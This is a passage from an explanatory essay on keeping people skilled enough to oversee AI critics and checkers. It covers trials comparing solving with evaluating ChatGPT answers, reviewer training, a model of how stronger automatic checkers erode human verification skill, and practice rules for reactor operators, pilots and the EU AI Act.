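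In *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026) report a trial that tested the question from the other direction, with 220 students on an algorithms course at Purdue University. Each of six assignments included a hard problem that ChatGPT usually got wrong, such as finding the longest roller-coaster ride possible with a set of spare parts. Half the students solved the problem. The others gave it to ChatGPT, then found and explained the errors in its answer. The groups swapped roles after the midterm exam.

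Students who had evaluated ChatGPT's answers did about as well in the exams as those who had solved the problems. One question on the final exam needed the same idea as one of the homework problems. On that question, students who had evaluated a solution to the homework problem averaged 5.4 points out of 15, and those who had solved it averaged 5.8. However, the groups worked differently on only one hard problem in each assignment. Everyone solved the other three exercises, so the groups differed little in how much they practiced solving problems.

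The trial doesn't show whether solving problems makes people better at finding errors, because the matched exam questions asked students to devise an algorithm. The homework marks suggest that the two tasks differ in difficulty. In the second half of the course, students averaged 6.7 out of 10 for evaluating a solution and 4.2 for producing one, although the teachers used different marking criteria.

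Software testing is closer to oversight, because a tester's job is to find faults in other people's work. Wang et al. (2026), in *More than a Judge*, gave testers machine feedback on their test reports and later had them test a new application. Their reports were still clearer and more adequate than at the start. But habits such as planning which parts of the application to test carried over less evenly, and an overseer needs those more than a well-organised report. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of practice.

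Some educators teach judging as a skill of its own. *The ICSE 2026 Shadow PC* (2026) describes a training programme for people who review research papers for a software engineering conference. Participants reviewed papers before seeing what experts had written about them, then discussed the differences. Later they reviewed more papers and criticised one another's reviews. *Beyond AI Delegation* (2026) cites research that supports this approach, in which Tai and colleagues found that people develop such judgement by practising assessment and comparison.

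A workplace could use its critic in the same way. It could occasionally ask people to find the faults in a colleague's or a machine's proposal before they see the critic's comments, so that they practise judging as well as proposing.

### What an overseer has to do

Oversight competence includes several abilities, and proposing exercises some of them better than others.

**Rejecting a mistaken critique.** People who have worked out a proposal can weigh their reasons for it against the critic's objection. This may have helped the technologists who used AIDA when its knowledge was inadequate. But the veterinary radiologists who committed to a reading first resisted the AI's correct findings as well as its mistakes, so their greater willingness to disagree doesn't show that they knew when to.

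Noticing a fault the critic missed is harder, because the fault is usually in the person's own reasoning and they have already overlooked it once. They may also take the critic's silence as approval. The image-search experiment found no significant increase in such misses, so the danger may be smaller than it sounds. But people who propose practice this skill only if they check their work before submitting it, and having a critic gives them less reason to check.

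The cursor experiment suggests that doing a task helps people judge a plan that someone else wrote. However, people who only submit their own proposals get no practice at working out another person's reasoning. Some of Anthropic's engineers said they needed extra effort to understand Claude's code because they hadn't written it.

**Working when the machine is unavailable.** The case for proposing is strongest here, because people who propose already do most of the task. They also know the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and someone who has only been watching lacks that knowledge in an emergency. But people who can work alone don't necessarily work well. The doctors in Maryland had always chosen their own prescriptions, yet once the antibiotic critic was off, many of the prescriptions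 they wrote were unnecessary.

**Training successors.** A human-first arrangement lets junior staff practise, but the critic may make comments that a senior colleague would otherwise have made, giving that colleague less practice at criticising other people's work. One of Anthropic's senior engineers said junior colleagues came with questions less often but got answers faster and learned more quickly. None of the studies described here measured how well people who work with a critic can train others.

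### Why a better critic can leave weaker overseers

Even if proposing preserves the right skills, employers must be willing to keep people doing it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why a better machine makes employers less willing to do so. In the model, people and an automatic checker both look for the same kind of error. An organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for and bears the full cost of any errors that get through.

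The model measures how well they can tell faulty work from sound work with an index called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is zero for someone who is guessing. It assumes that each source of evidence adds to the square of this index:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 represents what people could see without special training. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

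Suppose the checker contributes 2.25 to d′². With untrained people, the total is 2.5, and together they catch about 47% of errors. Adding 5.12 units of human skill raises this to 87%, so training is well worth its cost. Suppose instead that a much better checker contributes 16. With untrained people, it catches 99.1% of errors. The same amount of skill would add less than one percentage point, so the organisation has little reason to pay for training until the checker stops working.

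The table shows the skill that each organisation keeps and what happens when it loses its checker after a long period of normal working.

| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught with the checker | When the checker first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

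These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't measurements of any real workplace. The result can reverse if the checker helps skilled people more than unskilled ones. Over a long period, the organisation with the strongest checker still misses fewer errors than the one with the weakest, 8.8% compared with 15.0%, even counting the times when the checker is down. A weak fallback may therefore be acceptable for ordinary mistakes. It is more worrying if an attacker can choose when to cause an error, because they would wait for the checker to fail.

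A very good critic can also make deference a habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic is right in 98 of every 100 disagreements. A person who always defers makes two mistakes. Another person studies every disagreement and catches both of the critic's errors, but wrongly rejects five of its 98 valid objections, making five mistakes. Deferring therefore leads to fewer mistakes on average unless people can tell very accurately when the critic is wrong, and people who always defer get no practice at this.

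### If machines make better plans

The human-first arrangement may not last in workplaces where a machine can plan faster or better than people. Anthropic's records already show a move away from it. The company's coding assistant took about 10 consecutive actions without human input in February 2025, and about 21 by August. An employer who insisted on human proposals in such work would face delays, and perhaps worse plans.

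People could still practise proposing in training. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation can preserve a skill without preserving every task through which people learned it, because simulations or exercises may teach it instead. They cite a review which found that medical students learned certain skills better from simulation with deliberate practice than from ordinary clinical training. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, but pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses.

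Society can also let some skills go. In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, says he no longer knows how to read a map and doesn't mind. He still wants doctors to keep their skills, because their AI tools aren't always available. An organisation may need few people in reserve if it has a second, independent checker, or if it can safely stop work until the first one is repaired, which is possible for many office tasks but not for an aircraft in flight.

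### What institutions ask for

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the simplest to remedy of the harms it considers, at least in principle, because a school or employer can bring back the practice that the machine displaced. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Some industries already have rules for this kind of practice, and others rely on tests or general duties.

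| Who | What they must or should do |
|---|---|
| US reactor operators | Work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, practise specified emergencies and pass a yearly operating test |
| US airline pilots | Make at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days |
| Medical students, in some educators' courses | Reason through a problem before consulting AI, sometimes with laptops closed, and look for errors in AI output |
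| Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

The rules for reactor operators are the most complete, because they combine regular practice with a test. They also require an operator who falls short to complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the role. The pilots' rule, as Gan and Gan describe it, counts takeoffs and landings. But the airline pilots in the simulator experiment had most trouble with navigation and faulty instruments, and a pilot could meet the rule without practising either. Wachter notes that pilots must also pass simulator tests every six months, which could reveal these weaknesses if they cover those skills.

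Encouraging practice without recording it is less reliable. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government inspectors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

The medical educators' methods come closest to a human-first arrangement. Arthur Lazarus, a psychiatrist, advises, "Do the work first, consult AI second." One medical school also has students separate the accurate parts of an AI's output from the invented ones, which gives them practice at judging. The two exercises together cover more of an overseer's job than either alone, but the article reports no trial of whether they work.

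Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires organisations to choose competent overseers, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't say how those people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work. An organisation could therefore appoint an experienced overseer and let their skill fade for years. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for many high-risk systems will take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

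Periodic tests without the tool would show whether the practice is working, which would close much of this gap. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that someone has already verified and counting how many of them people find. The tests should also include sound work, since a person who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Testers should keep the planted errors separate from the critic's normal operation. Bainbridge warned that if managers made a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators would stop trusting it.

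An organisation also can't rely on retraining people after the machine fails. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. When the machine fails, the staff would need 37% more skill than the required minimum to avoid falling below it before the training takes effect.

### The missing measurements

Choosing between these remedies would be easier if researchers knew how everyday AI use changes people's skills. Fan looked for data linking a person's use of a general AI assistant to that person's later ability to work without it, and found none at any meaningful scale. The large usage records don't include skill tests, and the experiments that test people are small.

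Websites with built-in tests, such as the competitive programming site described earlier, come closer. Fan also cites a study of an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the problems that AI could easily answer. Their later results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, which would be expected if they were learning less and using AI when unsupervised. But other things also changed over those years, and the platform teaches a course and doesn't record how people use AI at work.

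Fan proposes following thousands of students who agree to share their AI conversations, and testing them without AI soon afterwards and again after a delay. A linked experiment would randomly assign people to receive answers, hints, feedback on their attempts or an evaluation of them. AI companies offer learning modes that give hints instead of answers, but Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of them improves learning.
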